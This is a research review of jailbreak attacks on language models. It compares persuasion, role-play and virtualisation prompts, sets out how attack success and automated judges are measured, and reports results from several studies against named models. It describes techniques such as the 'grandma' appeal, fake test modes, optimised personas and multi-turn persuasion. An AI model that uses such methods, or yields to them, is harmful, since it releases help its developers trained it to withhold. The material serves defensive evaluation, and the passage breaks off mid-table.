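# Resistance to persuasion, role-play and virtualisation jailbreaks, and the case for layered defences

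## Jailbreaks, safety layers and how success is counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a huge body of writing, then trains it further to act as an assistant. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for harmful help, such as a working fraud scheme or instructions for a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

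Jailbreaks include persuasion attacks, which give the model reasons or social pressure to comply; role-play attacks, which ask it to answer as a character who would not refuse; and virtualisation attacks, which set the request inside an invented scene whose rules permit the answer. Safety training stops only some of these attacks, so developers often add components that screen the model's inputs or check its outputs. Each component, including the safety training, is a layer of the defence.

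### What safety training changes

The basic method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, lists refusal examples among the usual material. These pair harmful requests with the refusals the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is likely to refuse such requests.

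Making a model likely to refuse does not remove its ability to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which the company uses in some of its tests of what the model could do. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as harmful. When it answered each request 100 times, with ordinary randomness in its output, half the requests drew at least one answer that an automated grader marked as harmful. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%. The researchers suggest that training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but they call this a hypothesis because some of the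 extra "successes" may be garbled text that the grader wrongly marked as harmful.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker here is a user who can only send text and read replies, which security researchers call black-box access. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) specifies that this excludes access to the weights, the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and every other internal state. Someone who holds the weights has stronger options, such as retraining the model until it stops refusing, which no filter on a company's servers can prevent.

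Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, add that the attack is direct, meaning that the person typing wants the harmful answer. In prompt injection, an outsider instead hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. Luo and Han also limit their attacker to single prompts with no conversation, whereas the definition of a jailbreak above allows a series of prompts.

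An attacker with text-only access can still try repeatedly, and an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to revise the next attempt. A model can also write the attacks, as in Franco's tests, which used an openly available model altered so that it no longer refuses.

### A secret recipe and the places to guard it

Suppose a shop that sells its own hot sauce puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant needs the ingredients to answer questions about allergies, but the shop does not want it to give away the recipe. A customer tries to get the recipe from the assistant. To prevent this, the shop can act on the model's weights, the customer's request or the assistant's answer.

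The shop changes the model's weights by having it trained on conversations in which customers ask for the recipe and the assistant politely declines. The refusal is then part of the model and needs no extra software, but a customer may find a way of asking that the training didn't cover.

A step acting on the request runs before the message reaches the model. It might be a guard model, which is a separate model trained to label messages as harmful or harmless, and which blocks any message whose sender seems to want the recipe. It might also be input rewriting, such as a summary that removes an elaborate story and leaves only the question. Both methods rely solely on the customer's words, which may hide the customer's purpose well.

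A step that acts on the reply runs after the assistant writes it and before the customer reads it. This is a natural place to catch the recipe, which has to appear in the reply in some form however cleverly the customer asked. But a filter that searches for the exact names of the ingredients will miss a reply that spells them backwards. An exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request that produced it, has a better chance of catching such a reply.

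Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, built almost exactly this as a public game, with a password in place of the recipe. Players send messages to a chatbot that knows the password, and each level guards it differently: with stricter instructions, a search for forbidden strings, a second model call that reads both the message and the reply, or a combination of these. In one example from the paper, a player gets past the string search by asking for the password in reverse. In about five weeks in late 2024, the team collected 279,675 prompts from 36,286 sessions.

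The shop's written instruction to keep the recipe secret is hard to classify. Such instructions usually go in the system prompt, a text the model receives before the customer's message. Pfister and colleagues count this as a defence inside the model, while Luo and Han class safety instructions of this kind as changes to the input. Luo and Han's classification fits better here, because the instruction changes what the model reads without changing its weights.

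### Per attempt and per goal

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, but much of the confusion about it is over what counts as one attack. A test with 100 harmful goals (things the attacker wants from the model) and 40 attempts at each has 4,000 attempts in total. If 80 of them produce a harmful answer, the success rate per attempt is 2%.

The rate per goal counts a goal as lost if any of its 40 attempts succeeds. The same 80 successes give a rate per goal of 2% if they come from two goals on which every attempt worked, and 80% if they are spread over 80 different goals. If every attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the expected rate per goal is about 55%, because all 40 attempts fail with probability 0.98^40, or about 0.45. In general, if each of K independent attempts has a chance p of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

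Real attempts do not fit the formula so neatly. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for one, ten and 100 attempts. Prompt injection is a different threat from jailbreaking, but success is counted the same way. The middle column applies the formula to the measured single-attempt success rate.

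| Attempts allowed | Formula, at 4.7% per attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works well for ten attempts but poorly for 100, most likely because targets differ in difficulty. Attacks on easy targets succeed early, while hard targets resist almost any number of repeats. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the success rate per goal from the rate per attempt alone. They have to measure it by running the stated number of attempts.

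Researchers have mixed the two up in print. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examine a 2023 paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an established rival on the same model. The new method could use the best of 392 answers per goal, while the rival had only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 by simply asking each of the original harmful questions 50 times, with the randomness set high. This succeeded on 83% of the questions. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored below 60% on that model, although a different judge had graded them.

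Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Franco divides confirmed successes by attempts, but in his tree-search attack each attempt is a whole search, in which the attacking model tries many wordings and keeps the promising ones. In another part of the study, he applied six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 goals. Of the 46,956 attempts, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate was 0.17% per attempt, but it could be as high as about 1% per goal if each success involved a different goal.

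### The judge

When a model is told to keep a secret, such as a recipe or a password, anyone can check whether the secret got out. Harmful answers are harder to recognise, and a large test produces too many answers for people to read. Testers therefore use an automated judge, which reads each request and answer and labels the answer harmful or not. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written grading rules.

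A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three small models. The success rate was 96.0% with a keyword judge, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

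Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors enter the rate. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In their example, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It errs in a different direction on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. False positives matter most for a well-defended model. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 3.9%, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false positives. More attempts per goal make this worse, since each harmless answer is another chance for a false positive.

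*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four open-weight models gave, mostly under attack. The judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that works by drawing very many answers looked the strongest, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. People labelled only answers that one automated judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result casts doubt on counts of successful attacks, which consist of flagged answers, but it does not show that judges are wrong half the time on all answers.

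Disguised requests also make success harder to measure. Hong and colleagues had one judge grade the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful question beside each answer and once with the attacker's rewritten prompt. The share marked harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Role-play and invented scenes also rewrite the question, so their measured success depends heavily on which version the judge reads.

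To deal with judge error, Franco sends every apparent success to five language models from different companies and counts it only if at least four label it harmful. Depending on the model and the attack, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of what the first grader had flagged. The panel members differed widely, with one labelling 66.5% of the answers harmful and another 20.0%. A panel is still a clear improvement on a single grader, although *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

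### False refusals

Every success rate needs a matching figure for false refusals, the harmless requests that a defence blocks or the model declines, because an assistant that answers nothing will never leak a secret. For example, a shop's assistant may have to keep a sauce recipe confidential. If a customer asks whether the sauce contains nuts and the filter blocks the reply because it names an ingredient, the shop may lose a sale or put a customer with an allergy at risk.

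Filters that stop attacks can also block many harmless requests. Hong and colleagues tested a crude answer filter, based on a list of forbidden phrases, on six commercially hosted models. It cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but raised refusals of harmless open-ended requests by 29.5 percentage points. Safety training in recent models leads to far fewer such refusals. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers added around Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses, because it chose a wide safety margin in areas such as cybersecurity.

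False refusal rates depend on the test questions as much as success rates do. Pfister and colleagues tested their defences on 1,000 everyday prompts and on 60 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, and most defences gave very different results on the two sets. They also found that strict instructions in the system prompt made the chatbot's ordinary answers shorter and changed their content even when it refused nothing, an effect that counting refusals would miss.

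These measures make it possible to test two questions about jailbreak defences. The first is whether robustness transfers, so that a model that resists persuasion also resists role-play and invented scenes when the same judge grades the answers and the attacker has the same number of tries. The second is how much added layers help. Screening requests and checking answers should lower the residual success rate, the rate that remains against the complete defence, but tests have to show by how much and how many harmless requests these layers block.

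## Persuasion, role-play and virtualisation told apart

To test transfer between families of jailbreak prompts, researchers first need a rule for sorting the prompts. One workable rule is to sort them by what the attacker changes while keeping the harmful goal the same. Persuasion changes the reasons for answering, role-play changes who is answering, and virtualisation changes the world in which the model answers.

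In the hot sauce shop example, a customer using persuasion might write that a hidden ingredient could harm someone with an allergy, so any responsible shop would share the whole recipe. This gives the assistant an argument for answering, but it is still the shop's assistant. A customer using role-play asks the assistant to speak as Old Marta, a cook who invented the sauce and tells everyone how she makes it. A customer using virtualisation describes a town where the law requires every shop to paint its recipes on the front wall, then asks for a description of this shop's wall. This customer neither argues that the real shop should publish anything nor asks the assistant to play a part. A customer can also combine the methods, for example by having Marta live in that town and a hungry grandchild beg her for the recipe.

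### Forty ways to persuade

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed classification of persuasion jailbreaks. It draws on psychology, sociology, marketing and communication research to list 40 techniques, each with a name, a definition and a harmless example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. A logical appeal, for instance, uses reasoning to influence people, with or without much information.

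| Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Information | Evidence; logical appeal |
| Credibility | Expert endorsement; testimonial from a non-expert; authority endorsement |
| Norms | Social proof; injunctive norm |
| Commitment | Foot-in-the-door; door-in-the-face; public commitment |
| Relationship | Alliance building; compliments; shared values; relationship leverage; loyalty appeals |
| Exchange | Favours; negotiation |
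| Appraisal | Encouragement; affirmation |
| Emotion | Positive appeal; negative appeal; storytelling |
| Information bias | Anchoring; priming; framing; confirmation bias |
| Linguistics | Reciprocity; compensation |
| Scarcity | Short supply; time pressure |
| Reflection | Reflective thinking |
| Threat | Threats |
| Deception | False promises; misrepresentation; false information |
| Social sabotage | Rumours; social punishment; creating dependency; exploiting weakness; discouragement |

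Zeng and colleagues count 13 strategies, although their table has these 15 headings. They class threats, deception and social sabotage as unethical because these harm the person they are used on. Some of the techniques hardly fit into a single prompt. Foot-in-the-door means starting with a small request to prepare the way for a larger one, and reciprocity here means adapting to the other party's style of speech. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that both need a conversation, but their experiments used single messages.

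Other researchers define the persuasion family differently. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) use only the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles: authority, reciprocity, commitment, social proof, liking, scarcity and unity. They also adopt a social science definition of persuasion that requires the recipient to keep their free will. This definition treats threats as coercion and so excludes them, whereas Zeng and colleagues include them.

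### Algorithm, instruction follower or communicator

Zeng and colleagues also sort jailbreaks by how the attacker treats the model. Some attackers treat it as an algorithm and add strings of gibberish that a program has found, or translate the request into a language rare in the training data. Attackers who use role-play or virtualisation treat it as an instruction follower and order it to adopt a character or enter an imaginary scene. Those who use persuasion treat it as a communicator that can respond to an argument or a plea much as a person might.

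The division helps to explain why persuasion attacks are hard to recognise. Many virtualisation attacks reuse a handwritten template, inserting a new request each time, while persuasive prompts have no fixed template and read like ordinary messages. But the three levels describe the attacker's approach and are not evidence of what happens inside the model. Zeng and colleagues themselves suggest that all jailbreaks may fundamentally be persuasion.

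The way an attacker produces a prompt also doesn't determine which family it belongs to. In one well-known automated attack, a second model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works. Zeng and colleagues note that the rewriting often produces personas or imaginary scenes without anyone having to ask for them.

Their notion of role-play is also a little wider than the one used here. Their example is telling the model that it is an expert in cybersecurity. This changes who is answering, but a real expert might well refuse the request.

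### Hard cases

The "grandma" appeal, which a Reddit user made famous, asks the model to speak as the user's late grandmother. In the sauce shop, a customer might write that they miss their grandmother terribly and ask the assistant to be her for a moment and describe the sauce she used to make. Zeng and colleagues classify the appeal as emotional persuasion, and use it to show what research on role-play and virtualisation had missed. But the prompt should be labelled as both persuasion and role-play, because it gives the model an emotional reason to answer and also asks it to speak as someone else. The prompt's success alone can't show which of these made the model comply.

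A customer who pretends to be a food inspector is using persuasion, because the claim gives the assistant a reason to trust the customer without asking it to play a character. Zeng and colleagues list this as misrepresentation. The word "persona" causes much of the confusion, because researchers use it both for the character a model plays and for the identity a requester claims. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) use it in the second sense in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*. They state that a requester who opens with a description of themselves is only giving context, and that role-play begins when the prompt tells the model to act as someone. If the supposed inspector asks the assistant to reply as a fellow inspector, the prompt becomes role-play as well.

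Framing can involve an imaginary case, which makes it look like virtualisation. The difference is whether the user wants an answer about the real world or the imaginary one. A customer might ask the assistant to imagine a child who falls ill because no one knew what was in the sauce, and then ask for the real recipe. This is persuasion, because the child is part of an argument about the real world. In the town with painted walls, the customer asks for the recipe as a fact about the town, so that is virtualisation. Some prompts will still be hard to classify, such as a long story that ends with a plea.

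Suppose instead that the customer sends the first line of a recipe card and asks the assistant to complete it. The customer has changed the task without offering a reason, character or invented world, so the attack belongs to none of the three families. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) place such text completion among attacks that give the model conflicting goals, and note that it overlaps with attacks that overload the model's attention. If the customer sets the card in a fictional kitchen where nobody keeps secrets, the attack also uses virtualisation.

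A customer might also tell the assistant that it is now running in a test mode without secrets. This fits the definition of virtualisation, which includes simulated systems with permissive rules. Giarrusso and colleagues put it in a separate family, privilege escalation, because the attacker pretends to have special powers over the software.

### How often persuasive prompts crossed the line

Zeng and colleagues measured the overlap in their own material. They had trained a language model to rewrite plain harmful requests, using one named persuasion technique each time. Three experts first labelled the same 40 prompts and discussed their disagreements. Each expert then labelled 80 more prompts alone, two per technique, for a total of 240.

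| What the experts found | Prompts | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt applied the intended technique | 223 | 92.92% |
| It told the model to adopt a persona | 24 | 10.00% |
| The requester adopted a persona | 21 | 8.75% |
| It used virtualisation | 19 | 7.92% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that persuasion overlaps little with other attacks. Under the definitions above, a persona adopted by the requester counts as part of persuasion. That leaves 24 prompts that overlap with role-play and 19 with virtualisation. A prompt could have both labels, so the share that overlaps with at least one of these families is between 10%, if every virtualisation prompt also gave the model a persona, and 17.9%, if none did.

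Even the higher figure is low, but the method made a low result likely. The writing model was told to apply one persuasion technique at a time, a limit that a real attacker has no reason to observe. The sample also contained only six prompts per technique, too few to show which techniques most often turn into role-play or virtualisation. Zeng and colleagues note that the overlap can arise naturally, since misrepresentation lends itself to a false identity and framing to an imaginary case.

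People mix methods far more when they can attack a model however they like. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. They then labelled the 1,364 dialogues by hand, using seven families of technique. Most dialogues received several labels, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 dialogues (51.0%) and persuasion in 250 (18.3%).

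The 51% covers role-play, fiction and "benign context framing", which Giarrusso and colleagues put into one family. Benign context framing includes telling the model that a request serves academic research, which the rule above would class as persuasion because it gives a reason for answering. Benign context framing occurred 240 times in combined attacks and was the only technique in another 51 dialogues, so classifying it differently could considerably change the balance between the two families. The figures also come from one class of students, who may have tried role-play first because it is the best-known trick.

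### Later taxonomies

Later researchers have not agreed on a common boundary. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four models attack nine others in ten-turn conversations. They describe the attackers' methods as ten persuasive strategies, developed mostly from conversations that two research assistants had labelled. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research setting in 68.56%, and a hypothetical situation in 65.67%. Giarrusso and colleagues would put both the research setting and the hypothetical situation under impersonation and fiction, so the two studies can classify the same message differently.

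Role-play and virtualisation are just as hard to tell apart. *AutoAdv* (2025), a paper on an automated attack, defines role-play to include fictional settings as well as characters. Its software labels successful prompts by keyword, and the word "scenario" triggers the labels for both role-play and hypothetical situations, so a prompt could be labelled role-play without asking the model to play anyone. Morasso and colleagues list role-play, virtualisation and persuasion as separate strategies, but their definition of virtualisation includes imaginary personas, and one of their role-play examples also puts emotional pressure on the model.

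Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies. They have separate labels for psychological manipulation, invented scenarios and role-play, but they mention scenario framing under both of the first two, and the persuasion attack in their experiments has both of those labels.

The scheme closest to the rule above is *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which classifies prompt injection attacks by the part of the text that the attacker changes. One of its six classes covers the reason to comply, and another covers the situation, which may be a world or a role. *PIAtlas* therefore separates persuasion from role-play and virtualisation but treats those two as one family. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled several thousand. The attacks usually combined several techniques, which suggests that Zeng and colleagues' single-technique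 prompts are unusual. But the collection leaves out datasets made up only of jailbreaks, so its proportions may not hold for jailbreaks.

Automated labelling adds errors of its own. Morasso and colleagues used a language model to sort prompts by strategy. Many of the prompts began with the requester's job and hobbies, which the model mistook for role-play, a label it gave to 20–25% of them. The researchers then rewrote the model's instructions, which made the labels more accurate. This also raised the share of a rival method's prompts labelled as role-play, so the comparison between the methods changed even though the attacks had not.

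Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 91 successful dialogues. On average it found 22% of the technique families that people had labelled, or 26% with the taxonomy in its instructions. The scores were low partly because GPT-5 had to name the techniques likely to succeed in the final reply without seeing that reply.

### Why the boundary matters for transfer

Suppose a developer trains a model to resist persuasion and then tests it on 100 prompts labelled as role-play. In 25 of them, the requester merely claims a profession, so those prompts are really persuasion. Before the training, 40% of each kind succeed. The training stops every persuasion prompt and has no effect on true role-play. The measured success rate falls from 40% to 30%, and the developer wrongly reports that some of the resistance transferred to role-play.

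Mixed prompts can produce the opposite error. A model that has learned to disregard emotional appeals may still comply with the grandma prompt because of the character. If the test lists that prompt as persuasion, the training will appear to have failed against persuasion. Mixed training data can also make results harder to interpret. Roughly one in ten of Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts gives the model a persona, so a model trained on them has seen a little role-play before any role-play test.

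Giving an attack several labels records that it mixes techniques, but does not show which technique made it work. Of the 16 attacks Hong and colleagues tested that need only text access, only one is labelled as psychological manipulation and only one as role-play, and both are also labelled as using invented scenarios. A difference in results between those two attacks could come from the family, the invented scenario or some detail of the wording. Hong and colleagues warn that labels alone do not establish causes. The results for their broader groups of attacks were also unstable. On the commercially hosted models, attacks that transform the text of a request had an advantage of 2.3 percentage points over other groups, but leaving out a single method turned this into a deficit of 1.7 points.

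A cleaner test would use matched prompts. For each harmful goal, researchers could write one version that adds only a reason, one that adds only a character and one that adds only an invented world, and then test combinations separately. The grandma appeal, for example, splits easily into one prompt that only appeals to grief and another that only asks the model to play the grandmother. Researchers who have only existing prompts can calculate the result twice, putting the disputed cases first in one family and then in the other. If transfer appears in only one of the two results, the evidence for it depends on how those cases are labelled.

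## Whether models that resist persuasion also resist role-play and invented scenes

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested their persuasive prompts on five models that are now obsolete. They rewrote 50 harmful goals using each of their 40 persuasion techniques and sent the prompts one at a time until one worked. A pass through the 40 techniques was one trial, so three trials allowed up to 120 prompts per goal. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

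Within three trials, persuasion jailbroke GPT-4 on 88% of the goals, GPT-3.5 on 86% and Llama 2 on 68%. It failed on every goal with Claude 1 and Claude 2, two early Anthropic models. Anyone who tested only persuasion would have concluded that the Claude models were very hard to jailbreak.

### Invented scenes on two early Claude models

Zeng and colleagues then tried virtualisation on the same two Claude models. They took 77 handwritten templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks and combined each with 50 harmful goals, which gave 3,850 attempts per model. They also made six new versions of each template. For three of them, they used the editing operations of GPTFuzzer, an automated attack. For the other three, they had ChatGPT rephrase the template, following a method called Masterkey.

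| Templates | Attempts per model | Successes on Claude 1 | Successes on Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,850 | 16 (0.42%) | 376 (9.77%) |
| GPTFuzzer variants | 11,550 | 9 (0.08%) | 473 (4.10%) |
| Masterkey variants | 11,550 | 44 (0.38%) | 420 (3.64%) |

The variants produced more successes on Claude 2 than the originals only because there were three times as many of them. Per attempt, they worked less than half as often. (A summariser placed in front of the models stopped every template in all three sets.)

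GPT-4's 88% and Claude 2's 9.77% are not comparable, because the persuasion rate is the share of goals achieved and the template rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. The two attacks can still be compared on the Claude models, where persuasion achieved no goals in three trials. All 6,000 persuasive prompts therefore failed, so the success rate per attempt was also zero. On Claude 2, 376 of 3,850 template prompts succeeded. Extra attempts don't explain the difference, since there were only 77 template prompts per goal, compared with 120 persuasive prompts.

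The figures do not show how many of the 50 goals the templates worked on. On Claude 2, the 376 successes could come from as few as five goals, if nearly every template worked on them, or could be spread over all 50. On Claude 1, the 16 successes could involve anywhere from one goal to 16. Zeng and colleagues ran this test only on Claude, so it is also unclear whether GPT-4, which was very easy to persuade, did any better or worse with invented scenes.

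The two Claude models also differ from each other. Persuasion failed completely on both, but the original templates worked more than 20 times as often on Claude 2 as on Claude 1.

### Persuasion, personas and disguises on newer models

Luo and Han compared many attacks using 100 harmful goals and measured success per goal, so each percentage is also a number of goals. Fixed personas got five attempts per goal, templates that disguise the request got 36, and attacks written by another language model got 80. As a baseline for each type of attack, Luo and Han also sent the plain request the same number of times.

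Two of the six models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), are recent enough to be of interest here.

| Attack | Attempts per goal | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 5% | 7% |
| Three well-known personas | 5 | 0–1% | 0% |
| Plain request | 36 | 6% | 8% |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | 36 | 24% | 97% |
| Request placed in a game or a list of questions (SequentialBreak) | 36 | 60% | 98% |
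| Plain request | 80 | 9% | 11% |
| Altered handwritten templates (GPTFuzzer) | 80 | 1% | 34% |
| Persuasion with 40 techniques | 80 | 3% | 41% |
| Nested rewriting (ReNeLLM) | 80 | 12% | 87% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, plain requests succeeded on nine goals in 80 attempts, while persuasive ones succeeded on three. Personas also did worse than plain requests on both models. Luo and Han think developers have probably trained newer models against these personas. They also suspect that some of the 100 goals no longer violate the companies' rules, which would explain why the models sometimes answer plain requests.

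SequentialBreak is the exception. It broke 60 goals on Claude Sonnet 4, most of those tested, while persuasion broke almost none. SequentialBreak had fewer than half as many attempts as persuasion, so the unequal budgets can't explain this gap either.

It is less clear whether that attack is virtualisation. SequentialBreak uses three templates. Two place the request in a game, which fits the definition of an invented scene with its own rules. The third hides the request in a bank of questions, which has no scene. The attack counts as successful on a goal if any of the three templates works, so the games might account for all of the 60% or very little of it.

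Nested rewriting is even harder to classify. ReNeLLM rewords the request and puts it inside another task, such as completing code or filling in a table. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) lists this method with persona and fictional-scenario attacks. But under the rule used here, such prompts belong to none of the three families unless the task is to continue a story, because a half-finished table has no characters or invented world. The method barely worked on Claude Sonnet 4, reaching 12% against a baseline of 9%.

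GPTFuzzer is the closest match to the templates that worked on Claude 2. On Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on one of 100 goals. Even if all 80 attempts at that goal succeeded, the success rate per attempt would be 1%, compared with 4.10% for the GPTFuzzer variants on Claude 2. The goals and the judge were different, but Anthropic seems to have largely fixed this weakness by 2025. SequentialBreak's success suggests that the fix did not cover every invented setting.

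GPT-4o has the opposite profile, with no losses to personas and 41% to persuasion. Here the budgets do distort the comparison. If every persuasive attempt had the same chance of success, 41% in 80 attempts would mean about 0.66% per attempt, and five attempts would break only about three goals in 100. The gap between 0% and 41% therefore greatly overstates the difference. Comparing each attack with its baseline is more informative. Personas lowered the number of lost goals from seven to none, while persuasion raised it from 11 to 41. GPT-4o's resistance to well-known personas did not extend to persuasion.

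Resistance did carry over in a weaker sense. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest attack success rate under persuasion, and also under SequentialBreak, CodeAttack, GPTFuzzer and nested rewriting. The model that is hardest to persuade may therefore also be the hardest of the group to jailbreak by other means. But this ranking has exceptions. One attack, a fixed template followed by an optimised string of characters, succeeded on 44% of goals against Claude Sonnet 4, 9% against GPT-4o and 2% against the much older Llama 2.

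Luo and Han switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, and left out the strongest models available in 2026 because most attacks on those had failed in trial runs. Their table is good evidence that a model's resistance can be very uneven, but it doesn't show how large the gaps are now.

### A persona that removes the refusal but not the resistance

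The three personas in Luo and Han's test are famous, and a model can resist them without resisting personas in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues searched for more effective ones in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025). They began with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, with names and plot removed. A language model then combined and reworded the descriptions over 40 rounds, and after each round the researchers kept those that led to the fewest refusals.

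On GPT-4o, the best persona reduced the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests from 99.2% to 0.8%, but the share of harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. Instead of refusing, GPT-4o mostly gave evasive or harmless replies.

Combining the persona with persuasion had a much larger effect:

| Attack on GPT-4o | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Persona alone | 0.8% | 4.4% |
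| Persuasion alone | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The persona added less than one percentage point to a plain request and 16.6 points to a persuasive one. Testing each family separately would have made GPT-4o look weak against persuasion but strong against the persona, and a developer might reasonably have decided that personas needed no further work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona makes the model less likely to refuse, which then helps the other attack. In a further experiment that supports this, they repeated the search on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, this time keeping the personas that led to the most harmful answers. On a second set of requests, the resulting persona was stronger by itself than the one chosen for low refusals (45.1% compared with 28.8%), but it did not make persuasion more effective. Persuasion reached 44.1% alone, 43.7% with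 the new persona, and 53.3% with the persona chosen for low refusals.

Zhang and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, which the sauce shop would normally write, so the attacker in these tests has an advantage that a customer would lack. When they tried their 35 starting personas in different positions on GPT-4o-mini, the best one lowered the refusal rate to 47.5% from the system prompt, but only to 62.7% from the beginning of the user's message and 84.8% from the end.

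Their success rate for persuasion alone, 54.6% with one answer per prompt, is also higher than the 41% that Luo and Han measured on GPT-4o after 80 attempts. More attempts cannot lower a success rate counted per goal, so the difference must come from the goals, the wording of the prompts, the model version or the judge, which makes comparisons within each study much more reliable than comparisons between them.

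### Persuasion with and without a simulated situation

Removing one part of a combined attack at a time shows how much weaker the attack becomes without it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, did this with BLUEPRINT, an attack that holds a conversation of up to four turns with the target model. One component chooses from 18 persuasion factors, such as authority, urgency and warmth. The other writes a situation: the time and place, who the requester is, and how the target model should understand the exchange. A third model then turns both into an ordinary message.

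In the sauce shop, the situation might be that a caterer is planning a school lunch for Friday and has been working through the menu with the shop's assistant. The factors for a given turn might be urgency and a clear description of the task. The caterer keeps the same identity as the conversation moves from the menu to the sauce.

The software tries up to 24 candidate strategies per goal to find a good sequence of factors. Chen and colleagues tested it with 80 harmful goals on six models, most of them from 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers, and only the highest of five scores counted.

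| Model | BLUEPRINT | Best of 11 other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 75.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.46 messages per goal, but this counts only the conversation that the search selected. An attacker would also have to run the failed candidates. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. When six models regraded the final answers, the share with the top score ranged from 48.7% to 71.1%, but all six judges agreed on which three models were more resistant.

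The results for GPT-5.1 show that resistance may not even carry over from one persuasion attack to another. CL-GSO, which searches through persuasion strategies but sends each one as a single message, succeeded on none of the 80 goals with 90 queries per goal. BLUEPRINT, which uses conversations, succeeded on 47. The two attacks differ in more than the number of turns, so the use of conversation may not fully explain the gap.

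CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, succeeded on 52.5% of goals against GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, but on only 5.0% against GPT-5.1. A developer who compared the two models using only BLUEPRINT would prefer GPT-OSS-120B and miss its weakness to CodeAttack.

### How much the situation adds

To find out which parts of BLUEPRINT mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the attack on GLM-4.7.

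| Version of the attack | Success rate | Goals lost, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0% | 60 |
| Without the simulated situation | 68.8% | 55 |
| Without factors that make the task concrete and doable | 56.2% | 45 |
| Without the promise of a benefit | 57.5% | 46 |
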